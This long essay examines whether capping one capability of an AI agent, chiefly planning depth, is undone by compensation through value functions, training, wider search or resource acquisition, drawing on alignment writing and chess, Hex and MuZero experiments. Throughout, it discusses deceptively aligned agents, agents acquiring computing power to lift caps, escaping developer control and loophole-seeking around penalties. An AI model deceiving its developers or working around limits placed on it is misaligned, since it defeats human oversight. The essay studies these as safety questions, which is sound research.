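# Can One Capability of an AI Agent Be Limited Without the Agent Making Up for It Elsewhere?

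## What it means to limit one capability, and what counts as compensation

An AI agent is a system that observes its environment and acts in it to reach goals. How well it does depends on what it learned in training, how much computing power and memory it has, which tools it can use, and how far ahead it can work out the results of its actions. Several researchers have proposed limiting just one of these, hoping to remove a dangerous ability while keeping the agent useful. Whether such a limit works depends on how far the other parts of the agent, or the people who build it, can make up for what the limit takes away.

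### Turning down the search

A simple version of the idea comes from online discussions of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. An agent that learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward can plan in two ways. It can search, using a model of the world to simulate and compare the results of different sequences of actions. It can also consult a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a given state. The value function runs no simulation when the agent uses it, but its estimates already contain some long-range planning, because training raises the estimate for, say, a chess position that tends to lead to a win forty moves later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction with chess programs. A program that searches a tree of moves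 plans explicitly, while a neural network that proposes a move instantly relies on learned behaviour that amounts to implicit planning.

The proposal is to move as much of the planning as possible into the search. People can inspect simulated states more easily than the inside of a value function, and subgoals that merely happened to earn reward in training are less likely to become goals in themselves. Developers can also limit the planning depth, the number of future steps the planner explicitly works through, to a dozen. A deceptively aligned agent behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals once nobody is able to correct it. According to the argument, an agent that cannot plan past a dozen steps cannot do this, because the payoff lies too far ahead. Bengio and colleagues list a similar measure, "making sure it can only plan over a short horizon", among ways to reduce the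 risk from agents.

The doubt is about what happens at the bottom of the search. A planner of depth n typically picks the actions that maximise

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·V(sₙ)

where each r is the reward at one step, γ is a discount factor a little below 1, and V(sₙ) is the value function's estimate for the state that the search reaches last. Turning down n shortens the sum. It does nothing to V, and V covers everything after step n. With an exact V, one step of search would choose as well as a thousand. Real value functions have errors, and there is a bound on how much a shallow search loses through them, but the long-range information does not vanish with the depth.

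Some engineers deliberately compensate for a short search. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a learned value term so that the search will not return short-sighted plans. In one simulated environment, a five-step planner did much better than a one-step planner. A nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one but reached the same final performance.

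Planning depth is different from planning horizon, which is how far into the future consequences count in an agent's choices, whether or not it works through the steps one by one. The dial in the proposal sets the depth, but deceptive alignment depends on the horizon. An agent with a short horizon is a different design. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines one that keeps acting indefinitely but plans in an imagined world that stops after N steps, so nothing after those steps affects its choices.

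### Stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the broader idea earlier, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called it stunting, which means limiting what an AI can do rather than shaping its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, gives two difficulties. It is hard to find a level of stunting at which the system is both safe and worth having. And if the developers restrict information, a strong AI may infer a great deal from the little it gets, in which case inference would compensate for the missing data.

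Readers in the discussion under the summary added particular intellectual faculties, processing speed, memory, and input and output channels to the list of things one might ration. They disagreed about whether having so many things to adjust helps. One thought that more dimensions make it easier to find the right amounts. Another, arguing from the effects of drugs on the brain, thought that targeted changes get harder when a mind has many modules, and that it would be better to slow down the communication that all the modules share. Slowing shared communication seems the more interesting suggestion, because it is an attempt to find a resource that nothing else in the system can replace.

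Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, give figures for stunting a machine so that it has general intelligence but no more ability than an average person. For computing power, they cite an upper estimate for the human brain of 10¹⁷ operations per second. For storage, they favour about 10⁷ bits, a figure from Alan Turing, and call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because a machine with that much could store an offline copy of Wikipedia.

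They then concede that the hardware caps are not enough. The brain's methods may not be optimal, so a machine with fewer operations might get more out of each. It might also buy computing power online. They therefore add a ban on self-modification and suggest encrypting the source code. They argue that a machine of at most human intelligence could not talk people into changing its code, because that would take superhuman powers of manipulation. But this assumes that the caps have already worked, and people often persuade each other without superhuman powers.

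### What a bound limits, and what it might secure

A resource is anything that lets an agent do more when more of it is available, such as search steps, memory, knowledge, running time, tools or permissions. A bound sets a maximum on one resource or component and leaves the others unrestricted. Compensation occurs when an agent recovers performance lost to a bound by using more of the unrestricted resources.

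Suppose an agent scores 80 on a task with a ten-step search and 50 with a three-step search. Its developers then train a better value function, keep the three-step search, and the score rises to 70. Compensation has recovered two thirds of the loss. If the score had stayed at 80 when the search was shortened, the limit would have been slack, and there would have been no loss to compensate for.

A bound might secure any of three things, and people slide between them easily.

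- **The component stays within its limit.** The search routine never goes past step twelve. Engineers can check this by reading the code or the logs.
- **The capability stays limited.** The agent cannot choose well where the consequences lie more than twelve steps off. No inspection of the search routine establishes that, because the value function might supply what the search lacks. Somebody has to test the whole agent.
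- **The harmful outcome does not happen.** The agent does not deceive its developers, or does not escape their control.

The search-depth proposal infers the outcome directly from the limit on the component. Even for an agent with no value function, that inference would need an argument about how much each step accomplishes. Twelve moves of a robot arm amount to a gesture, but twelve steps such as "hire a contractor" or "copy these files to that server" amount to a project. The inference can also fail in the other direction. An agent might recover its ordinary performance by means that don't help it deceive, in which case the bound would prevent the harm without limiting much else.

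Bengio and colleagues argue that restricting an AI's actions to the internet limits it less than it may seem. They point to what human hackers can do, and note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

Their own proposal is about outcomes. They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness, and intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they have in mind, so eliminating any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Eliminating a pillar is a much stronger step than reducing it. They also don't rely entirely on this argument. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, which estimates the probabilities of answers to questions and pursues no goals, restricts two pillars because they want redundancy in the safety design.

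### Who or what makes up the loss

Sometimes the agent compensates for a limit through its own choices. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) derives this from the amount of computation that planning requires. Computing the exact value of a possible future takes a long recursion, so an agent with limited resources has to approximate. Better approximations would let it achieve more of its goal, so if its model of the world includes its own resource limits, it will choose actions that get it more computing resources. Buying computing power online, the possibility that worried Trazzi and Yampolskiy, is this sort of compensation, and so is handing the work to a successor agent without the limit. A chess program with a capped search can't compensate this way, because it has no representation of the cap and no move that would lift it.

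Compensation can also come from the training process or the designer, without the agent choosing to compensate. If developers train an agent with the bound already in place, the training algorithm adjusts whatever it still can to increase the reward. Designers also compensate on purpose. *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* compares two ways of helping a planner that cannot search deep enough. The designer can give it an estimate of the value of the last states it reaches, or rewrite its reward function so that it behaves better. For many agents, every such value estimate has a reward function that produces equivalent behaviour, but some reward functions have no equivalent value estimate. A rule that banned value estimates at the end of the search would therefore still let designers rewrite the reward, which is the more general method.

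Most of this effort is well meant. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers consider agents that optimise less strongly, such as a satisficer, which takes the first action above some threshold of value, or a quantilizer, which picks at random among the top few per cent of actions. They expect such designs to restrict planning and execution generally, and to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. When a safe design performs worse, they generally recommend improving its performance. That is compensation by the definition above, and it is welcome as long as it does not restore the ability that the limit was meant to remove.

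Users, like designers, can supply the missing pillar from outside the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results.

Finally, the substitute may already exist in the system. The clearest example is the value function in a shallow search, which held its long-range estimates before anyone reduced the search depth. A reader discussing Bostrom's chapter brought up strokes, which destroy some brain modules but leave most intact, and mentioned a patient who still worked out a way to dial a phone in under two minutes. This is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how quickly redundancy can compensate for a loss, without retraining or new resources.

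These routes call for different checks. A monitor could notice the actions an agent takes to acquire computing power, but redundancy produces no such actions.

### A model with two inputs

Economists have a standard function for asking how well one input replaces another. According to *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), Arrow and colleagues introduced it in 1961 for capital and labour. Let x be the bounded resource, z the free one and y the performance that results:

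y = (a·x^r + (1−a)·z^r)^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much x counts. The exponent r, which cannot exceed 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−r), which is above 1 when r is positive and below 1 when r is negative.

Now fix x at 1, set a to 0.5, and let z grow.

| Free resource z | y when r = −1 | y when r = 0 | y when r = 0.5 |
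|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550.25 |

With r = −1, the formula reduces to y = 2z/(1+z), which never reaches 2. The bounded input, x, is then an essential resource, because a shortage of it caps performance however much z the agent gets. With r = 0.5, performance grows without limit as z increases, so x is replaceable.

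Suppose a developer cuts x in half and wants to restore the old performance of 1. With r = 0.5, raising z from 1 to about 1.67 is enough. With r = −1, the new ceiling on performance is exactly 1, which no finite z can reach. The rate of substitution is the amount of z needed to replace one unit of x at equal performance. For small changes, it equals (a/(1−a))·(z/x)^(1−r). At x = 1 and z = 9, this rate is 3 when r = 0.5 and 81 when r = −1.

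The middle column, r = 0, is a borderline case that matters for safety proposals. The formula there is y = √(x·z), its limit as r approaches 0. Enough z can make up for any partial cut in x, but when x = 0, performance is zero regardless of z. If an agent's components combined this way, a safety measure would have to remove a component entirely, because the agent could compensate for a partial limit with enough of the other component.

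Limiting an essential resource can still leave a very high ceiling on performance. When r is negative, the ceiling is x·a^(1/r), which rises steeply as r approaches zero. The same issue arises in economic work on whether AI could speed up AI research with a fixed stock of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats computing power and cognitive labour as the two inputs, and the answer depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through r = −0.2, where the inputs are complements and progress is capped at about 30 times its current pace. (Equal weights in the formula above give 2⁵, or 32.) A safety bound that let performance grow thirtyfold would do little to limit the agent.

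The ceiling on output can also rise while the limit on the scarce input stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research that uses scarce human labour, L, and unrestricted computing power. If AI can do a share α of the research tasks, output cannot exceed L·(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much computing power is available. At the paper's elasticity, σ = 0.61, this ceiling is about 6 times L when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times L when it can do nine tenths, because fewer tasks then need human labour.

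None of this gives a value of r for search depth and value functions, or even defines a unit of value function. A constant r is also a strong assumption. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* criticises it in climate models, on the grounds that replacing one technology with another tends to get easier as the new one spreads. Similarly, a clumsy workaround in an AI agent could well improve once developers have a reason to work on it.

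### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, makes a well-known argument that limits on AI systems tend to fail, which may seem to apply here. It appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. His example is an AI with the goal of producing human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, and the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise all the known drugs, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise forcible drugging by the AI, and then by machines in general, and it prepares to pay humans to do it. Each patch moves the optimum to the nearest option it does not cover. After enough patches, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and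 the problem seems solved, until the AI becomes capable enough to resist further editing and finds a way to alter human brains directly.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three preconditions:

1. The AI selects actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked option will also favour a similar one.
2. The domain is rich, so nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of the blocked option. In tic-tac-toe one can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.
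3. The AI has no exact specification of what people value in the domain. A chess program does have one, because the rules define what counts as winning.

Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics led to fleets that used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow these swaps. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

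Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, tells a smaller version of this story. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, they forbid that too, and the pattern repeats with other colours. Armstrong is more hopeful, suggesting that the robot could perhaps treat the bans as examples and learn what they have in common. He leaves open whether this would work for restrictions very different from the examples, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate its owners instead.

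Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital. He accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it described a separate problem. A system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties seemed to him "totally doomed" for many reasons, so he took the argument as a case against building such systems and expected sensible developers to be working on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and guessed that Christiano thought otherwise because of designs in which an agent does what an overseer would approve of. He expected that those designs would also turn out to maximise something once somebody spelled out the architecture.

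Whoever is right, the argument is about forbidden actions. A penalty removes some options without weakening the agent's search for others, and in a rich domain the next-best option is usually almost as good. A cap on depth or memory weakens the search itself, and there need not be another search that works almost as well. The argument applies directly to such a cap only when the agent can act on the limit, for example by obtaining more computing power. It does not cover redundancy at all, because an agent whose value function already reflects the distant future doesn't need to look for a loophole in the depth limit. A limit on a resource may therefore hold even when all three of Yudkowsky's preconditions are present, and it may fail when they are absent.

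## Capping the search depth of a planner that keeps its value function

A depth cap is unusually easy to study when the planner keeps its value function, because the capped depth and the unchanged value function appear in the same formula. Researchers have also varied both for years, mostly to save computing time and not for safety.

### The planner and its error bound

A depth-limited planner goes through the same cycle at every move:

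1. From the current state, it uses a model of the world to simulate many sequences of H actions.
2. It scores each sequence with the formula of the previous section (where the depth H was written n), using the value function for the last state.
3. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and discards the rest.
4. It observes the state that results and starts again.

Because the planner starts a new search after every move, a search depth of five moves does not stop it from finishing a task that takes five hundred.

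Suppose the value function is wrong by at most e in any state, the model of the world is exact, and the search always finds the best sequence. How much reward can the planner lose compared with an optimal one?

At depth one, the planner scores each action by its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If those estimates are off by at most e, the planner can overrate the result of a bad action by e and underrate the result of the best action by e, so it can pick an action that is worse by up to 2γe. It can make the same mistake at every later move, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2γe·(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is 2γe/(1−γ). *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) credits this result to Singh and Yee.

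Deeper search shrinks the error before it can do harm. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner of depth H chooses exactly as a depth-one planner would with an improved value function, namely the original after H−1 Bellman updates. A Bellman update replaces the estimate for each state with the best available sum of immediate reward and γ times the estimate for the next state. The reward is exact, so only the discounted part carries the old error over, and each update multiplies the largest error by γ or less. After H−1 updates the error is at most γ^(H−1)·e. Putting that into the depth-one result gives the standard bound:

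loss ≤ 2·γ^H·e / (1−γ)

If the developers cut the search depth from 20 to 5, they can keep the same guarantee only by using a value function whose largest error is γ¹⁵ times the old function's.

| γ | Maximum loss at depth 20 | Maximum loss at depth 5 | Maximum loss at depth 1 | Error allowed after a cut from 20 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4e | 11.8e | 18e | 21% of the old error |
| 0.99 | 164e | 190e | 198e | 86% |
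| 0.999 | 1,960e | 1,990e | 1,998e | 98.5% |

Making up for one lost step of depth takes a 10% reduction in the value function's error at γ = 0.9, but only a 1% reduction at γ = 0.99. This is awkward for the safety proposal, because deceptive alignment requires a long horizon, which means a γ close to 1, where distant consequences count for a lot. Such agents need the smallest improvement in their value function to replace a step of depth. At e = 0 the bound gives no loss at any depth, and Efroni and colleagues also note that one step is then enough.

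The bound is a worst-case guarantee and a poor prediction of performance. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no agent can collect more than 1/(1−γ) in total, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. A maximum loss of 190e is therefore uninformative unless e is below about 0.53, or half a per cent of the range. Few learned value functions are likely to be that accurate in every state, yet agents that use them can still do well. Errors reduce the agent's reward only when they change which plan scores highest. An agent whose value function is 50 too high in every state has a very large e but loses no reward, because the error raises every plan's score equally.

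Still, a better proof is unlikely to remove the dependence on depth. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent receives predictions for the next K steps, and proves that the worst-case loss from stopping at K is of the order γ^K/(1−γ).

The derivation also assumed an exact model, but most agents outside board games have to learn theirs. Sikchi and colleagues add a term for the model's errors, which accumulate as the simulation gets longer. Searching deeper therefore helps while the value function is the larger source of error and hurts once the model is. Their formula, repeated in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), divides by 1−γ^H instead of 1−γ, which suits a planner that carries out all H actions before planning again.

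For many simulated robots, deeper planning starts to hurt performance at a fairly shallow depth. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning depth of trained agents, keeping their weights fixed. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, agents on three of the four tasks scored 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at their usual six steps, and planning took three to five times as much computation. *VIGOR* (2026) describes a depth of three as standard practice for planners of this family and finds that deeper ones learn more slowly. The proposal's cap of a dozen steps would restrict such agents little or not at all.

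### What counts as a step

An agent can also plan further ahead, without a better value function or a deeper search, by bundling several moves into each step. Ten steps of twenty moves each reach two hundred moves ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per move, the value function's error is multiplied by 0.90 after ten single moves and by 0.13 after ten bundles. The planner is less flexible, however, because it can only combine the bundles it considers, so it may miss a plan that needs a small adjustment in the middle of one. It also needs a model that can predict the state at the end of a whole bundle.

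*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) presents such a model. Its planner divides the horizon into chunks and predicts the result of each chunk in a single jump. Short jumps suit fine control, and long ones suit distant goals, partly because the model runs fewer times and its errors have fewer chances to accumulate. One version starts with long jumps and shortens them towards the end of the plan. All the versions use the same trained weights, so switching from short jumps to long ones takes no retraining. Capping the number of times the planner may call its model would therefore limit its computation but barely limit how far ahead it could plan.

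Two-layer planners complicate this further. In *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026), an upper layer plans in coarse steps and a lower layer fills in the movements. Once the remaining distance is short enough, the lower layer aims directly at the final goal. In the standard test with nearby goals, this handover comes at step 40. When the researchers cut the upper layer's horizon to three and kept the weights fixed, it came at step 30, and the median run first reached the goal at step 35. The shorter horizon changed which layer did the planning, which is different from making the whole agent short-sighted.

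Counting elementary moves instead of planning steps closes the gap in a board game, where everyone agrees on what a move is. But even there the rule must define which moves count, because rollouts can continue well past a cap that applies only to the levels at which the planner compares options. In a rollout, the program plays on from the end of its search with a fixed policy, without comparing alternatives. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a substitute for long lookahead.

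The rule must also specify whether it limits the depth of every search or only the average depth. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) describes an agent that chooses the depth separately for each state, based on its current value estimates, and performs well in a maze and on Atari video games. Under a cap on average depth, an agent like this could look one step ahead most of the time and search much further in the states where that helps, which a cap on every search would prevent.

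### What width can replace

The width of a search is the number of alternatives it compares at each level. A narrow search may miss the best sequence even within its permitted depth, and Sikchi and colleagues give this loss its own term in their bound. More width reduces that term, eventually to zero. With twenty legal moves and a depth of five, there are 3.2 million sequences. Once the planner has compared them all, more width can't help, and the error of the value function at the bottom of the search is unchanged. In the two-input model, depth is therefore essential relative to width, whereas a better value function can raise the maximum performance possible at the capped depth.

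A wider search can even make an agent play worse. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added an exhaustive tree search to agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. The search used the real game emulator, so its model had no errors. Scores often fell, in some cases to the level of random play, and the drop was worst at depth one.

Their example from Breakout, a game of bat and ball, explains why. The ball is falling to the left, so the agent should move left. The agent had nearly always done so in training, so it had rarely seen the states that follow a move to the right, and its value function overrated them. The search then chose the move whose value was most overestimated. The agent and its one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout, and in about 2% in another game, Frostbite. A penalty on the less familiar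 branches solved the problem, more than doubled the original agents' scores in several games, and made deeper search reliably better.

The claim that one step of search is enough with a good value function holds only if the function is good in the states that the search visits, including those that result from actions the agent would never take.

### MuZero with a shallow tree

The most direct experiment on search depth is in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), which studied MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) had introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. MuZero learns a model of each game that predicts rewards, good moves and the value of positions. A tree search uses these predictions to choose actions,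 and training adjusts the model towards the results of the search.

Search therefore does three jobs in MuZero: it supplies targets for training, it picks the actions that generate training data, and it picks actions when the finished agent plays. Hamrick and colleagues switched these on and off across eight tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the full system 100%, the median results were:

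| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to pick actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but not in play | 90.3% |
| Everywhere | 100% |

Removing search from the finished agent reduced its performance by about a tenth, while removing it from training as well reduced performance by more than half. If a developer trains an agent with a deep search and caps the search only at release, the cap comes too late to remove most of what the search contributed, which is already in the network's weights.

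A second experiment capped the search depth during training at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it uncapped. The total number of simulations stayed the same, so a shallower tree had more simulations at each level. The researchers then measured how well the trained network played without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of two gave reasonable results even in Go (on a small board) and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The number of simulations, by contrast, mattered in every task.

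| Task | Deeper trees in training | Search in the finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board | Helped | Crucial |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | Helped | Crucial |
| Sokoban | Helped | Small gain |
| Ms. Pacman | Helped | Little effect |
| Minipacman | Hurt | Little effect, harmful in large amounts |
| Hero | No clear effect, possibly harmful when very deep | Little effect |
| Cheetah, Humanoid (simulated bodies) | No clear effect | Little effect |

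So two steps of search, plus a value function and enough simulations, could replace a search of unlimited depth in much of this set. But Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, don't demand much reasoning. If so, the losses were small partly because the tasks were easy and didn't need much deep search.

### Exchange rates in Hex and chess

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training compute can make up for less search during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and every agent trained with search trees of 64 nodes. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, then had snapshots for the 9×9 board play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

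For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute. This held down to a search tree with a single node. At that rate, an agent needs about 1.8 times as much training compute to make up for halving its search, and about 200 times as much to make up for going from 512 nodes to one.

This constant ratio corresponds to the borderline case r = 0 in the two-input model, with nearly equal weights on search (0.46) and training (0.54). In that model, no amount of the free input helps once the bounded one reaches zero. In Hex, however, the search can't go below one node, and an agent with one node already uses its network to choose moves. Enough training can therefore make up for even the tightest cap, at least over the range that Jones covered.

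The result surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to take much less compute than training. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet.

These experiments are old, and the agents were tiny by present standards, but the Hex figure is still cited. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses it as evidence of a clear trade between training and search, while noting that little comparable evidence existed for language models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also gives the ratio of 10 to 15.

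A newer measurement comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026). Braun trained a network with 6.3 million parameters by self-play for two and a half days, then trained a second network, 13.4 times smaller, on positions from the first network's games. Strength is measured in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Searches per move | Large network | Small network |
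|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | – |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The small network with 100,000 searches is about as strong as the large one with 1,000. If a regulator had capped the small player at 1,000 searches, its developers could have swapped in the larger network and kept about the same strength. They would even have saved computing time. An earlier small network of about the same size managed only three times as many searches as its teacher in the same time, so the larger network's searches each take longer, but nowhere near a hundred times longer.

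A cap on the large network would have been harder to work around. Going from 100,000 searches to 1,000 lowers its rating by 326 points, and further training could no longer recover them. Late in the run, nine more hours of training raised the average rating by 3 points. An even larger network that started from the same abilities matched it but did not surpass it. Braun expects that real progress would need a different training method. One candidate is more search during self-play, which a cap that covered training would rule out. The weaker player could easily make up for a cap because a better network was already available, but someone would have had to develop a better network for the strongest player in the project.

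Braun also tested a version of the search that examines sixteen positions at once instead of one after another, so that it chooses where to look next without the results still in progress. With 1,000 searches per move, this version was about 45 points weaker, which is within the margin of error, and matches ran roughly eleven times faster. With 100 searches per move, it was about 235 points weaker. Parallel work can thus replace sequential work quite well, but only when the search budget is large.

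The chess figures have some limitations. Deeper searches used more parallelism, the ratings come from matches of 100 games, and the small network played only one opponent. More important for the safety proposal, both Jones and Braun limited the amount of search, not its depth. A cap on depth alone would let a program use the same number of searches on a wider tree.

### Where depth was hard to replace

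*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested the effect of search depth in simulated manipulation tasks. The test mixed an expert's sequence of actions with 100 random ones and checked where the planner's scoring ranked it, with 0 as the best possible percentile. For goals 20 steps away, a planner that simulated only 5 steps ranked the expert's sequence at percentile 33 on average. With 10 steps the average was 16, and with 20 steps the expert's sequence came first every time. Training the model to predict 20 steps in a row did not help at depth 5, where the average was slightly worse, at 37. In one task, closing a drawer, this version ranked the expert's sequence at percentile 95, so almost any random sequence would have scored better. After five steps, the score contained too little information about a goal 20 steps away.

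Unfamiliar situations are a third hard case for MuZero, after Go and Acrobot. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with an exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, as one would expect if search compensates for the network's lack of experience. But the benefit levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved, and very large searches reduced performance because they relied on the same faulty value estimates.

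The best argument for capping search depth is therefore that the cap might limit an agent more in deceiving its developers or escaping their control than in its everyday work. Most agents would never have done either before, so the value function would have little direct experience to draw on. How much more the cap limits them there depends on how the value function generalises. An agent that has learned from many ordinary tasks that extra access and permissions are useful later can rate the first steps of an escape highly without ever having escaped. Errors in unfamiliar situations also don't necessarily make an agent cautious. In the Atari experiments, the shallow search chose unfamiliar actions because the value function overrated them.

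## Chess and Sokoban networks that play without a search routine

At a search depth of zero, the lowest possible setting, an agent simulates no future states. It runs its network on the current situation and acts on the output. The MuZero results suggest that such an agent can still benefit from earlier searches. In amortised planning, a search program analyses a huge number of situations, and a network learns to predict the program's outputs. The trained network then acts with little or no search of its own, because every decision draws on the searches done during training.

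### Learning from a search engine's verdicts

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network can play chess without a search routine. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. The largest had 270 million parameters.

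The player chooses a move by making one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) for each legal move and taking the move with the highest estimate. The passes are independent, and no separate routine computes the position that a move would lead to, so the network's weights handle even the single step that a depth-one planner would simulate.

In fast games against humans on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move. It can't have memorised them, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional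 tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggest that the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable.

Their tournament among programs gives an idea of how much search adds to playing strength. It included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. All figures are in Elo points.

| System | Network picks a move directly | Network scores every option | With search |
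|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer, and Stockfish, its teacher | – | 2,299 | 2,711 |

Search adds between 412 and 478 rating points to a network that already evaluates every option. The transformer's expected score against its teacher is about 9%.

A larger network makes up some of this, but slowly. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling the size added 40. At 40 points per doubling, the transformer would need about ten more doublings to match its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether size alone could close the gap. Improving the design seems more efficient than adding parameters. They mention newer Leela networks that are about as large as theirs but play better and need less computation.

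The player also used search in some positions. When it was winning overwhelmingly, the network gave several moves nearly the same top score and sometimes switched between plans until it was no longer winning. To fix this, the researchers had Stockfish confirm that the position was won and choose the move, which an inspection of the network alone would not have revealed.

### Future moves inside Leela

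A high rating doesn't show whether a network looks ahead internally or just recognises good moves by their appearance. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They took Leela's network, which had learned to predict the moves that a tree search prefers, and ran it without the search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations (the intermediate numbers of its computation) for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a future move in the activations for the squares where it would take place.

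The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In these studies, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the starting player's second turn.

Their main intervention was activation patching. They altered each board slightly so that the best move changed but the weaker network was hardly affected. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations of one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. If Leela's answer got worse, that square had been carrying information the network needed. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle reduced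 the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that carries information between squares, often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. When they set only this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

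Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to predict where the third move would land. It was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not working out the move itself.

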